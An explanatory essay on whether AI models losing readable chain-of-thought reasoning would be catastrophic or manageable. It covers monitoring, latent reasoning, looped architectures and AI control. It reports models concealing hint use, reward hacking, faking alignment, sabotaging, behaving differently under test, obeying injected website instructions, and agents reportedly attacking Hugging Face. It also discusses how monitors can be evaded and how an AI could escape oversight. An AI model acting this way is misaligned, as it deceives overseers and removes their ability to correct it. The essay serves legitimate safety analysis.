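# Would losing readable AI reasoning be a catastrophic risk or a manageable engineering problem?

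## What readable AI reasoning is and what the dispute is about

The most capable AI models of 2026 are large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on a very large body of human writing. Before such a model answers a hard question or takes an action such as running a computer command, it usually writes out intermediate steps in more or less ordinary language. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT). Developers read it, or more often have a second AI model read it, to see whether the first model is cheating on its task, sabotaging it, or following instructions an attacker has planted.

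AI developers monitor their models' reasoning, a practice called chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, because they cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). That paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. OpenAI researchers wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more reserved. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends CoT monitoring as one layer of defence among several and warns that developers could easily lose it.

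Nobody set out to make models open to this kind of supervision. Korbak, a researcher in the field, recalls in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that ten years earlier people expected capable AI agents to reason entirely in long lists of numbers, which would have left overseers only behaviour to judge. Models came to reason in words by luck, and future models might not. Some researchers think losing readable reasoning would sharply raise the risk of losing control of AI. Others think developers could manage the loss, and a third group doubts that the text ever gave much protection.

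### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading models use a type of neural network called the transformer, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers at each position with numbers from earlier positions to compute new lists for the next layer. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. The model turns the final layer's list for the last token into a probability for every token it could write next, then picks one and adds it to the text. One pass through the layers is called a forward pass. It produces one token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

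A model has a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but a step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can do in one pass.

Suppose a toy model has four layers, each of which can do one arithmetic operation. Its task is to start with 3, add 4, multiply by 2, subtract 5, multiply by 3, add 1, divide by 4, multiply by 6 and subtract 2. Each of these eight steps needs the result of the one before. In a single forward pass, the four layers reach 7, 14, 9 and 27, and then the model has to produce a token. It can only guess if that token must be the final answer, but if it can write down its working, it writes "27". The next pass starts from 27 and reaches 28, 7, 42 and 40, which is the answer. Anyone reading the output can see the halfway result.

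Could the second pass have picked up the 27 without the written token? It can consult activations from earlier positions, but only level by level: its second layer sees what the first layer produced there, its third layer what the second produced, and so on up. A result that first appears in the fourth layer comes too late for the layers that would have to do the next sums. Only the written token gets it back to the bottom of the stack. (Meaningless filler tokens can also improve a model's answers, as Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, notes, but they do so by adding room for parallel work.)

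Real models have many more layers, and no layer corresponds neatly to one sum. They also memorise shortcuts. But the limit still applies to them, and researchers have begun to measure it as opaque serial depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this as the longest computation a system can do without interpretable intermediate steps.

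The limit forces information into the text but doesn't ensure that anyone else can understand it. The text is usually readable because models start out by imitating human writing and so tend to use words the way people do. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to a correct final answer. In the plain version of this method, no reward depends on the content of the CoT. That matters for safety because a model that isn't rewarded for sounding well behaved in its CoT is under little pressure to leave an incriminating plan out of it.

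A model may therefore write out its plan for two reasons, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls necessity and propensity. If a task is hard enough, the model can't do it without writing out the steps. On easier tasks it may still write them out of habit, but it could lose that habit much more easily than it could lose the need for written steps on hard tasks.

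### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating legibility, faithfulness and monitorability as the same property. A CoT is legible if a human or another model can read and understand it, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For a CoT, the practical test is how well a given monitor can detect or predict a given behaviour from what the model writes and does, so any claim about how monitorable a model is must specify both the behaviour and the monitor.

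An April 2025 experiment by Anthropic shows that reasoning can be legible without being faithful or reliable for monitoring. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press account, the researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The text was perfectly legible, but by this measure it was mostly unfaithful, and a monitor reading only the text would have missed most uses of the hint.

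The measure is open to dispute. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026, as Exame also reports, that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test passed other measures of faithfulness.

A CoT can also support a safety argument even if it is unfaithful in places. Schulz describes an argument with two parts: the model cannot do the dangerous thing without written reasoning, and a monitor will notice that reasoning when it appears. If the danger is that a model copies itself out of the company's servers, the argument fails only if the model can work out the escape without the monitor noticing. Padding in the CoT, or reasons made up after the fact for some harmless choice, would not weaken it. Using a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write it down. The 25%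 figure is therefore a good guide to how far one can trust a model's account of a quick decision, but not to how often a long plan would stay hidden.

The remaining combination is a CoT that faithfully records the model's reasoning, but in a private shorthand. It would be useless to a human reader, though another model might be able to follow it.

### Four ways to lose it

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for AISI, lists more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI could degrade. Many of them concern other problems, such as models that recognise when they are being tested. The ones that relate to readable reasoning fall into four groups.

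A model's chain of thought (CoT) can drift away from ordinary language because reinforcement learning rewards right answers regardless of how the reasoning is written. Schulz cites evaluations of OpenAI's o3 model in which the CoT already used words in non-standard ways. Two things limit this drift. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and its final answers still have to make sense to people.

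Optimisation pressure is training that directly or indirectly rewards or penalises what the CoT says. If a developer penalises text that mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it but keep cheating. Penalising the length of the CoT or the wording of the final answer could also change what the model writes down. Developers can apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI did so, and that the company's own investigation concluded that substantial effects were unlikely.

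In latent reasoning, a model carries its intermediate steps in activations instead of text. This is informally called neuralese, though writers disagree about where it begins. One design feeds the last layer's activations back into the first layer without producing a token in between. Another, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs some layers several times for each token. If the toy model had run its four layers twice, it would have reached 40 without writing 27. An anonymous source cited by Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* claims that OpenAI used a looped transformer in GPT-6 Astra.

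Finally, models may need less written working because they get better. An improved model does more in each forward pass, as if each layer of the toy model had learned to do two sums. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that base models (models before reinforcement learning) that predict text more accurately also reason better without any CoT.

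Developers have some choice about the first three. They decide what to reward and which design to build, and they can watch for drift. It is hard to see how they could refuse the fourth and go on making more capable models. Pachocki and his colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their CoT as they grow more intelligent, though they call the two things they measured imperfect proxies. (The second was how far a model can control what it writes in its CoT, which reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase.)

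### What "catastrophic" and "manageable" mean

The catastrophe at issue is loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes this as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. An agent that deletes a customer's database does serious harm, but this is not loss of control, because someone can switch the agent off and restore the backup. The most extreme case is an AI takeover. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

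That figure covers takeover from every cause. The question here is narrower: how much risk would the loss of readable reasoning add? Calling the loss catastrophic means that it would add substantially to the chance of an irreversible loss of control. Calling it manageable means that the addition would be small, either because developers can keep the text readable at a bearable cost or because other safeguards would catch what the text now reveals. A simple formula shows where the disagreements enter:

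added risk = chance of a dangerous attempt × (chance of a miss without readable reasoning − chance of a miss with it) × chance that a missed attempt is irreversible

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model makes a dangerous attempt. Overseers would miss 20% of attempts with readable reasoning and 60% without it, and one missed attempt in ten does irreversible damage. Losing readable reasoning then adds 10% × (60% − 20%) × 10%, or 0.4 percentage points, to the risk of irreversible damage. This triples the risk, from 0.2% to 0.6%. If other safeguards cut the miss rate without readable reasoning from 60% to 25%, the loss adds 0.05 points.

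Those who fear the loss think the gap in the brackets is wide and the last factor is not small. Those who think it manageable expect to bring the 60% miss rate down. Sceptics about CoT dispute the 20% miss rate, arguing that if overseers already miss nearly 60% of the attempts that matter, losing CoT would make little difference.

The second calculation may understate the added risk, because it assumes that the new safeguards do nothing while the text is still readable. If they also cut misses with readable text from 20% to 10%, the gap is 15 points and the added risk is 0.15. The right comparison depends on whether developers would build those safeguards anyway or only after the text stopped being readable.

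The gap can even be negative, meaning that the monitor does worse when it sees the CoT. In a simulated security test that Exame reports, one OpenAI model checked the records of another and missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions. It missed 51% when it also saw the full CoT, perhaps because plausible explanations made it less suspicious. OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop, so this is thin evidence about monitoring in general, but it is enough reason not to assume that the gap is positive.

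"Miss" also has to cover cases where a developer runs no monitor or ignores its alerts, as the 2026 essay *What is neuralese?* suggests happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The two miss rates can be compared only at the same rate of false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything misses nothing.

The formula leaves out repeated attempts. Suppose a dangerous system keeps trying until it either does irreversible damage or is caught and permanently shut down. With readable reasoning, each attempt has an 80% chance of being caught and a 2% chance (20% × 10%) of doing irreversible damage, so the chance that the damage comes first is 2 in 82, or about 2.4%. Without readable reasoning, it is 6 in 46, or about 13%. Multiplying the difference by the 10% chance that the system is dangerous gives an added risk of about 1.1 percentage points,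 compared with 0.4 from the formula.

It also treats the chance of a dangerous attempt as fixed, although access to reasoning text affects it. In UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, oversight includes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Researchers read CoTs to find out what a model is aiming at before it acts, and to notice when a test has gone wrong because of a bug or because the model has recognised it as a test. If losing these uses of reasoning text raised the chance of a dangerous attempt from 10% to 15%, the added risk in the first example would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 points. Investigation affects the last factor, because people who discover an attempt late may still be able to contain it if they can work out what the system did and why. Without the reasoning text, they would have to do that from its actions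 and activations.

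## The case that the loss would be a catastrophic risk

The people most alarmed by the prospect of unreadable reasoning tend to make their argument in pieces. Put together, it has five premises:

1. A capable model may come to pursue aims that its developers did not intend.
2. Such a model may behave well until it can do irreversible damage, so its behaviour alone may reveal the problem too late.
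3. A model has to work out a complicated and dangerous act in writing, so the plan appears in readable words before the act.
4. No other tool now gives developers this warning as cheaply or on as many models.
5. Models are becoming more dangerous, and nothing will be ready to replace the warning in time.

If all five hold, a developer who gives up readable reasoning loses the main early warning just when it matters most. "Aim" here means an outcome that a model's actions reliably steer towards, whether or not the model wants anything.

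### The paper that 41 researchers signed

The most widely signed version of this case is a July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, UK AISI, universities and independent research groups. Four more people endorsed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. All of them spoke for themselves, not their employers. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and two safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Fourteen months later, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo reacted with alarm to reports about OpenAI's new model.

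Plain reinforcement learning neither rewards nor penalises the content of the chain of thought (CoT), so Korbak and colleagues compare the CoT to activations. Training shapes both only by how useful they are, so both may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The older method of asking an ordinary chatbot to think step by step lacks this advantage, because developers have trained everything such a chatbot writes to look helpful and harmless.

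The case also depends on models needing to write out their reasoning. Sabotage, or a model copying itself out of a company's servers, takes planning and stealth, so it is probably too hard to do without written reasoning. "Chain of Thought Monitorability" uses the term "externalised reasoning property" for this need to write, together with the readability of what the model writes. The paper cites models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw, and one that explained it was transferring money because a website had told it to.

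The paper is more cautious than the five premises. It concedes that a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, even on a hard task. It leaves open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, since a model routinely trusted with high-stakes decisions could do great damage with simple reasoning. It also says that later models may learn to disguise what they write. Finally, it warns that a clean CoT is not strong evidence of safety on tasks that don't require written reasoning, and could create a false sense of safety.

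They also allow that a developer might reasonably accept some loss, for example if rewarding good reasoning directly made models much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. In a post introducing the paper, Korbak and colleagues described CoT monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not work on a superintelligent system, even if it still reasoned in English. The long list of names therefore supports the claim that readable reasoning is valuable and easy to lose, but it doesn't show that 41 researchers think the loss would be catastrophic.

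### Which premises are facts and which are judgements

Researchers can measure whether any given model writes out its dangerous plans on a given task. The premise about unintended aims is already true in a weak form. Korbak and colleagues cite models that exploited flaws in their reward, and models that pretended to have aims their developers would approve of while their CoT suggested otherwise. For a catastrophe, a future model would have to hold an unintended aim across many situations and act on it when the stakes are high. Nobody can observe that yet, so people have to judge how likely it is.

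The claim that behaviour gives too little warning is hard to test in the important case, because a model that successfully hides its aims is recorded as safe. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind puts a model in realistic situations, taken from actual use, where it could sabotage the work. They think this may catch early schemers but guess that it would miss very competent ones. They write that a test that could reliably expose a model feigning good behaviour would be hugely important but looks very intractable.

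They also found that models may behave worse when they recognise a test. Gemini did so because it treated the test as an exercise in strategy. Test behaviour can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. An overseer who sees only the sabotage can't tell whether the model is playing along with a test or intends real harm, but the reasoning text may show which.

Developers can test whether other tools work as well as reading the CoT, at least for the tools available at the time. The evidence so far favours those who worry about losing it. Shah and Farquhar report that their interpretability researchers moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders, a once-prominent way of breaking activations into meaningful parts, after mostly negative results on practical tasks. Reading the CoT takes little effort by comparison, because the model writes it anyway. But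 thousands of agents can produce millions of pages, and developers then have to rely on AI monitors that make mistakes.

The last premise combines a fact, that the danger has grown, with a forecast about whether substitutes for readable reasoning will arrive in time. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that AI systems were unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack. A year later, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on their own, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Informed people disagree about the forecast. In his report for AISI, which draws on 25 expert interviews, Taylor finds that much of today's oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, though he personally considers current oversight "pretty decent".

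Shah and Farquhar agree with much of this analysis but are less alarmed. They recall that when their team took up the subject, the prevailing view was that CoTs were unfaithful and therefore effectively useless. They replied that CoTs were unfaithful mostly on easy tasks. They now consider it a major achievement to have helped persuade the field that readable reasoning is worth keeping. But they are also preparing to lose it, and expect to rely on AI control when that happens, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model tries to subvert them.

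### Latent reasoning in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, describes what the loss might look like at its worst. In it, latent reasoning is one of the breakthroughs that make AI systems much more capable, but it also removes their overseers' best way of monitoring them.

The argument starts with how little information a written token can carry back to a model's early layers. A model that chooses among about 100,000 tokens passes back at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, with each one. That is about the size of a single number in its activations. The final layer produces several thousand such numbers, so feeding them all back to the early layers could carry more than 1,000 times as much information per step.

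The scenario tentatively suggests that no leading company had already adopted this design because it made training too inefficient. An ordinary model can train on predicting every word of a sentence at once, because the training text already supplies the correct earlier words. If each step also needs the activations from the step before, the model has to process the sentence one word at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle. The scenario assumes that by April 2027 researchers have reduced this inefficiency and increased the benefit enough to make the design worthwhile.

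The models in the story can then reason for long stretches without writing anything down. Their long-term memory also changes from written notes to stores of numbers, some of which are shared by all the agents working for one company. To learn what a model is thinking, researchers have to ask it for a summary or try to interpret the numbers with limited tools. The summary is not much use if the model has something to hide. According to Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, this is why the scenario treats the technique as a prelude to AIs that escape human monitoring.

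The authors thought this step mattered a good deal. They wrote that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. They added that drift into an artificial language, or training that makes English reasoning look nice, could lead to much the same outcome without a new architecture.

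A scenario can't establish how likely its events are, but readers can check the mechanism it describes. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing. A model with 100 layers has to write something down after each tenth of the plan, and a monitor may catch it at any of those points. If the model can run its 100 layers ten times before writing anything, it can finish the plan before the monitor has anything to read. A model with 1,000 ordinary layers would be just as worrying for the same reason.

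Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* generalises the point. When a model reasons in text, its longest unread computation is one forward pass, however long the session lasts. When a model reasons in activations, that computation is one forward pass multiplied by the number of latent steps, so 1,000 steps make the unread chain 1,000 times as long. Redwood expects that even enormous growth in ordinary transformers would lengthen the chain only a little. People worried about losing readable reasoning care so much about architecture because a single design decision could remove the one-pass limit.

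However, reasoning in numbers can be readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google DeepMind model that passes partly numerical states from one step to the next. They found it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary model it is based on. They caution that the result may depend on how developers trained this model, and that heavier reinforcement learning could make its internal states much more opaque.

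The scenario's version doesn't exist yet either. According to Astral Codex Ten, developers can't yet train a model to keep looping until it has solved a whole problem, because models learn to reason partly by imitating people's written reasoning.

### Costs beyond the missed warning

Developers use readable reasoning to check whether their training worked, as well as to catch bad plans. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop sabotaging its tasks, and the sabotage stops. The training may have removed the aim behind the sabotage, or it may have taught the model to recognise when someone is checking. These look the same in any test that the model recognises. If nobody has trained the CoT to look good, it gives some evidence about which happened.

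Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) says that a full explanation of a misbehaving model would cover what the model tends to do, what motives explain that behavior, which situations bring it out, and which training conditions caused it. To identify the training conditions, investigators may want the CoTs from the training runs, which can show what sort of reasoning the rewards were strengthening. Without those CoTs, a developer who finds a dangerous tendency may be able to suppress it but not to tell where it came from or whether the next model will have it.

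Researchers could measure how much harder misbehaviour is to explain when reasoning is less readable. Redwood Research suggests auditing games, in which one team builds a model with a known but realistic flaw and another team tries to diagnose it using the CoT and other tools. If auditors do much worse on a new kind of architecture, that architecture has made misbehaviour harder to explain, even if monitors still catch individual bad acts. Korbak and colleagues argue that the longer reasoning stays readable, the more science researchers can do on capable models while the problem is still relatively easy.

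Readable reasoning also gives investigators a record after an incident. Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

Investigation can also clear a model of suspicion. Shah and Farquhar describe cases where a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself and their team traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. A company that can't tell a misunderstanding from a dangerous aim may shut down a harmless system or dismiss a real warning as a misunderstanding. The second mistake seems more likely when a product launch depends on the answer.

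Shah and Farquhar mention another benefit, the bootstrapping of control monitors. They don't elaborate, but presumably monitors with access to the reasoning can identify examples of misbehaviour, which developers can use to build monitors that need less information. If so, losing readable reasoning early would also weaken the substitutes for it.

Developers now run many copies of a model together, and a monitor can read the messages between them as long as they are in text. Redwood Research is concerned about designs in which the copies would exchange activations instead. One copy might give another copy part of its cache, the stored activations that a model keeps from text it has already processed. Copies might also write to a shared memory that holds numbers rather than text. Even a monitor that read every CoT in full would miss any messages in which the copies agreed on a plan this way.

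Opaque serial depth, the usual measure of unread computation, could also fail to capture unreadable communication between agents. Redwood Research notes that sharing caches might increase this depth only slightly and still let copies of a model communicate in ways that should worry overseers. A company could report a reassuringly low depth for its model while running a large group of agents whose messages nobody can read. Redwood therefore asks companies to disclose how their agents communicate as well as each model's opaque serial depth.

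### The alarm of September 2026

*The Information*, a technology publication, reported at the start of September 2026 that Astra used a looped transformer. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that OpenAI cared deeply about CoT monitoring.

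These were quick reactions to a news story. Greenblatt and Adler both made their judgements conditional on the story being true, and Adler wrote before Pachocki had replied. In the remarks that Hashim and Kahn quote, no one gives a probability of catastrophe or estimates how much the change would add to it. Several of the experts in Kahn's account were less worried about Astra than about the precedent it might set for other companies. Kokotajlo likewise began his reply to Pachocki by raising the possibility that OpenAI itself would go no further.

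Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works with Buck Shlegeris, another signatory of the 2025 paper, published a fuller version of the reasoning on 10 September. In a much calmer tone, it argues that opaque recurrence and opaque communication "could rapidly make it much harder" to monitor models, but it doesn't call for a ban. It asks companies to disclose how much unread computation their designs allow, to let outsiders check the figures, and to test whether their models can be trained to hide a task from a CoT monitor.

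According to the companion document, a factor of two is only partly reassuring. A looped model need not be deeper than an ordinary one. In Redwood Research's example, two runs through 60 layers replace 120 layers. But developers can then increase the number of runs, and Redwood estimates that even a doubling of depth equals years of growth at the ordinary rate. This is a good reason to track depth closely. Whether a doubling is dangerous depends on what a model can do with the extra steps, which we can't tell from depth alone.

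### Does the case assume what it needs to prove?

One objection is that this argument assumes models will have misaligned aims. If developers succeed in training models that do what people intend, unreadable reasoning is only an inconvenience.

People who see a catastrophic risk can reply that a serious possibility of misaligned aims is enough for their argument. Nobody can yet rule that possibility out, and a precaution can be worth taking even if the danger never appears. Monitors also catch some harm that doesn't depend on hidden aims. The model that transferred money because of instructions on a website was obeying an attacker, and a model that cheats on a badly designed test may be doing what its training rewarded. Readable reasoning is useful in ordinary operation for catching such failures, though few of them would lead to an irreversible loss of control.

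The case for catastrophic risk therefore depends on how likely misaligned aims are. In the invented example from the previous section, a 10% chance of a dangerous attempt meant that losing readable reasoning added 0.4 percentage points to the risk of irreversible damage. Someone who accepts all the other numbers but puts that chance at 0.1% gets an added risk of 0.004 points, or one in 25,000. That person can agree with every claim about architecture, monitoring and forensics and still reasonably deny that the loss would be a catastrophic risk.

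But a figure as low as 0.1% needs evidence. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model can recognise the tests, and interpretability tools can't yet show whether the figure is right. Much of the remaining evidence would have to come from reading what models write while they work on hard problems. A developer who gave up readable reasoning because its current models were safe would therefore find it harder to check whether its next models were safe.

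## The case that the loss could be managed

People who take the calmer view doubt that losing readable reasoning would change very much, though they seldom call it worthless. Every model already does some unread thinking inside each forward pass, and developers have worked with such models for years. If a new design adds more unread thinking, developers can measure the increase and decide how much to accept. They also have safeguards that don't depend on reading the text, such as testing a less readable model before releasing it and withholding its riskier uses. Tools for reading activations are improving too, so the text may matter less by the time developers lose it.

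### Two claims that sound alike

Much of the reassurance about OpenAI's Astra was that its reasoning is still readable. Evidence for that claim is not evidence that losing readability would be tolerable.

Pachocki made only the first claim. He gave his comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's as a reason to think that little had changed. In the same statement, which the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces, he called chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring fragile and said it was "trending in a negative direction" for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, is even further from making the second claim. The Stack reports that when Astra came out, he wrote that he was deeply worried by the trend and that CoT monitoring "has no good substitute now".

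Sebastian Raschka, who writes books and articles about how language models work, also supports the first claim. He argues that looping, or running the same layers more than once, doesn't suppress written reasoning any more than adding ordinary layers does. His example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, which saves memory. He also isn't alarmed that Astra writes less for a given level of accuracy. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and he doubts that anyone is very worried that Sol is much harder to interpret.

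That last comparison shows that people didn't worry, but they may have had reason to. Larger models do get more done without writing out their reasoning, so perhaps someone should have complained about Sol. Raschka's argument also doesn't cover what a developer should do if the text stops being informative.

Few people argue outright that losing readable reasoning would be manageable. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* makes the boldest case, suggesting that the change could even help. The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so training that improves the answers also affects the reasoning, and the unnamed author expects readable text to fail eventually for this reason. A model that reasons in activations might put a whole thought into one list of numbers. An interpretability tool could then examine that list by itself, which may be easier than deciphering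 a dozen words of private jargon that all depend on one another. The author thinks this main point is about 80% likely to be false.

Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security says in TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* that companies should stop relying on what models write, "start monitoring what agents actually do at runtime", and be able to stop an agent mid-action. He has a commercial interest in this advice. He still thinks a model that explains itself less is harder to catch.

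Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind probably comes closest to a considered version of the view that the loss could be managed, because it is preparing to rely on AI control once reasoning is no longer readable. But the team also campaigned to keep reasoning readable, so the case for manageability has to be assembled largely from the work of people who would rather avoid the loss.

### How much unread thinking is too much

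One argument is that looping a model's layers differs only in degree from adding more of them. Running the layers twice adds no more unread computation than building a model with twice as many layers, which developers were always free to do. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and nobody treated the doubling as a loss of oversight.

If depth is a matter of degree, we can ask how much would be dangerous. The researcher Fabien Roger has suggested testing whether a model still relies mainly on text by checking that it performs no more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through recognisable words. He counts about 400 in one forward pass of GPT-3, so a model of that depth could run its layers 250 times per token and stay within the limit. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) gives some evidence that today's models are well below a dangerous level. It reports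 that they struggle to work out long plans in activations alone, and calls this a safety margin for chain-of-thought monitoring.

Limits on computing may also hold depth down. Each extra loop uses computing that could have produced more written tokens, so a given amount of computing has some best mix of loops and tokens. Judging by published models, that mix seems to involve few loops. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training, but ByteDance's later Ouro used four, and the 20-billion-parameter Loopie uses two. These figures come from *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, whose author had an AI model survey the literature and hadn't read most of the papers. The author also knew of no direct test of more loops at the scale of a leading model.

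A monitorability budget requires a way to measure monitorability as well as a limit. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test sets for monitorability, along with code for a score called g-mean². This score, the square of a standard statistic called the g-mean, is the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless behaviour it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and leaves 90% of harmless behaviour unflagged scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, so a developer can't improve the score just by making the monitor flag more cases.

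According to TechRadar, Pachocki said at Astra's launch that if monitoring got too weak, "we will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." A developer with a monitoring score, a minimum acceptable score and a planned response to falling below it would have most of what it needs to manage a gradual decline.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks limiting depth is a poor safeguard. He had been asking specialists in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what computations of limited depth can do, whether a cap on depth gives much protection. So far they had all said that only a very low cap does, and he calls a cap in the hundreds "a fake bound". If he is right, Roger's line is far too generous. Even the depth of current models would not be reassuring by itself, and developers would need tests showing that a particular model can't plan an attack without writing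 out its reasoning.

Greenblatt worries that a developer could train a model to use many loops, release it with few, and keep the rest in reserve. Someone could then turn up the number of loops like a "dial" under competitive pressure. Huginn shows that this is possible at small scale, since its developers could run it at 64 loops although it had rarely used that many in training. Adding layers to an ordinary model, by contrast, would require a new and more expensive training run. Looping may therefore be equivalent to enlarging a model in today's version, yet still let a developer cheaply produce a much deeper version next month.

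The limit is also vague. In the remarks TechRadar quotes, Pachocki spoke of degradation "beyond a certain level" but did not give the level. His comparison with GPT-4 does at least provide a fixed reference point, which matters because a company that allowed each new model twice the unread depth of the last would reach 16 times the original depth in four generations.

Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company was keeping to its budget. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to publish, covering how natural and how faithful the chain of thought (CoT) is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the CoT improves detection. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. Redwood Research wants independently verified reports on whether a new method disproportionately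 increases what models can do without a CoT, relative to their other abilities. Until companies publish something like this, measuring and budgeting the loss is more a possible practice than an existing one.

### Layers of defence

The Frontier Model Forum's brief comes as close as any official document to accepting that the loss might be worthwhile. The forum treats CoT monitoring as part of "defense-in-depth", the use of several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, and says that other considerations may override its advice. Like Korbak and colleagues, it accepts that process supervision, which grades a model's reasoning steps as well as its answers, may be worth some loss of monitorability.

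But the forum advises developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning until interpretability offers "similar levels of insight". It says interpretability doesn't offer that yet.

OpenAI ranks its safeguards in a similar way. Its safety overview for Astra calls alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, the primary lever against misbehaviour, and monitoring an additional layer. OpenAI runs that monitoring whenever outside customers' copies of Astra use tools. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* says the team mostly studies chain of thought but cares about any form of monitoring or auditing. Another recent OpenAI advertisement includes "preparing for potential losses of Chain-of-Thought monitorability" in the work. Preparing for the loss doesn't show that OpenAI thinks it would be acceptable.

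To see how much the other layers help, suppose a developer has three monitors that read the CoT, watch actions and read activations, and each misses 30% of dangerous attempts (an invented figure). If their failures are unrelated, 2.7% of attempts get past all three. Without the CoT monitor, 9% get past the other two. That is an increase of about six percentage points, and adding another independent safeguard of the same quality would reverse it.

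Now suppose that in a fifth of attempts the model understands its overseers well enough to beat both the action monitor and the activation monitor. In the other four fifths, each monitor misses one attempt in eight. Each still misses 30% overall, so testing them separately would give the same results as before, but together they now miss about 21%.

The effect of losing the CoT monitor then depends on how many of the difficult fifth of attempts it catches. If it misses them too, removing it raises the combined miss rate by only about one percentage point. If it catches three quarters of them, removing it raises that rate from about 5% to about 21%. So shared failures don't automatically make losing the CoT worse. Counting the remaining layers doesn't show how bad the loss would be either, because that depends on how many attempts can be detected only by reading the CoT.

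Safeguards may well fail together. All of them are applied to the same model, and a model that can recognise a test may behave well under every monitor at once. Developers also use the CoT to judge whether alignment training has worked, so without it they would have less evidence that this layer, which OpenAI calls primary, is working.

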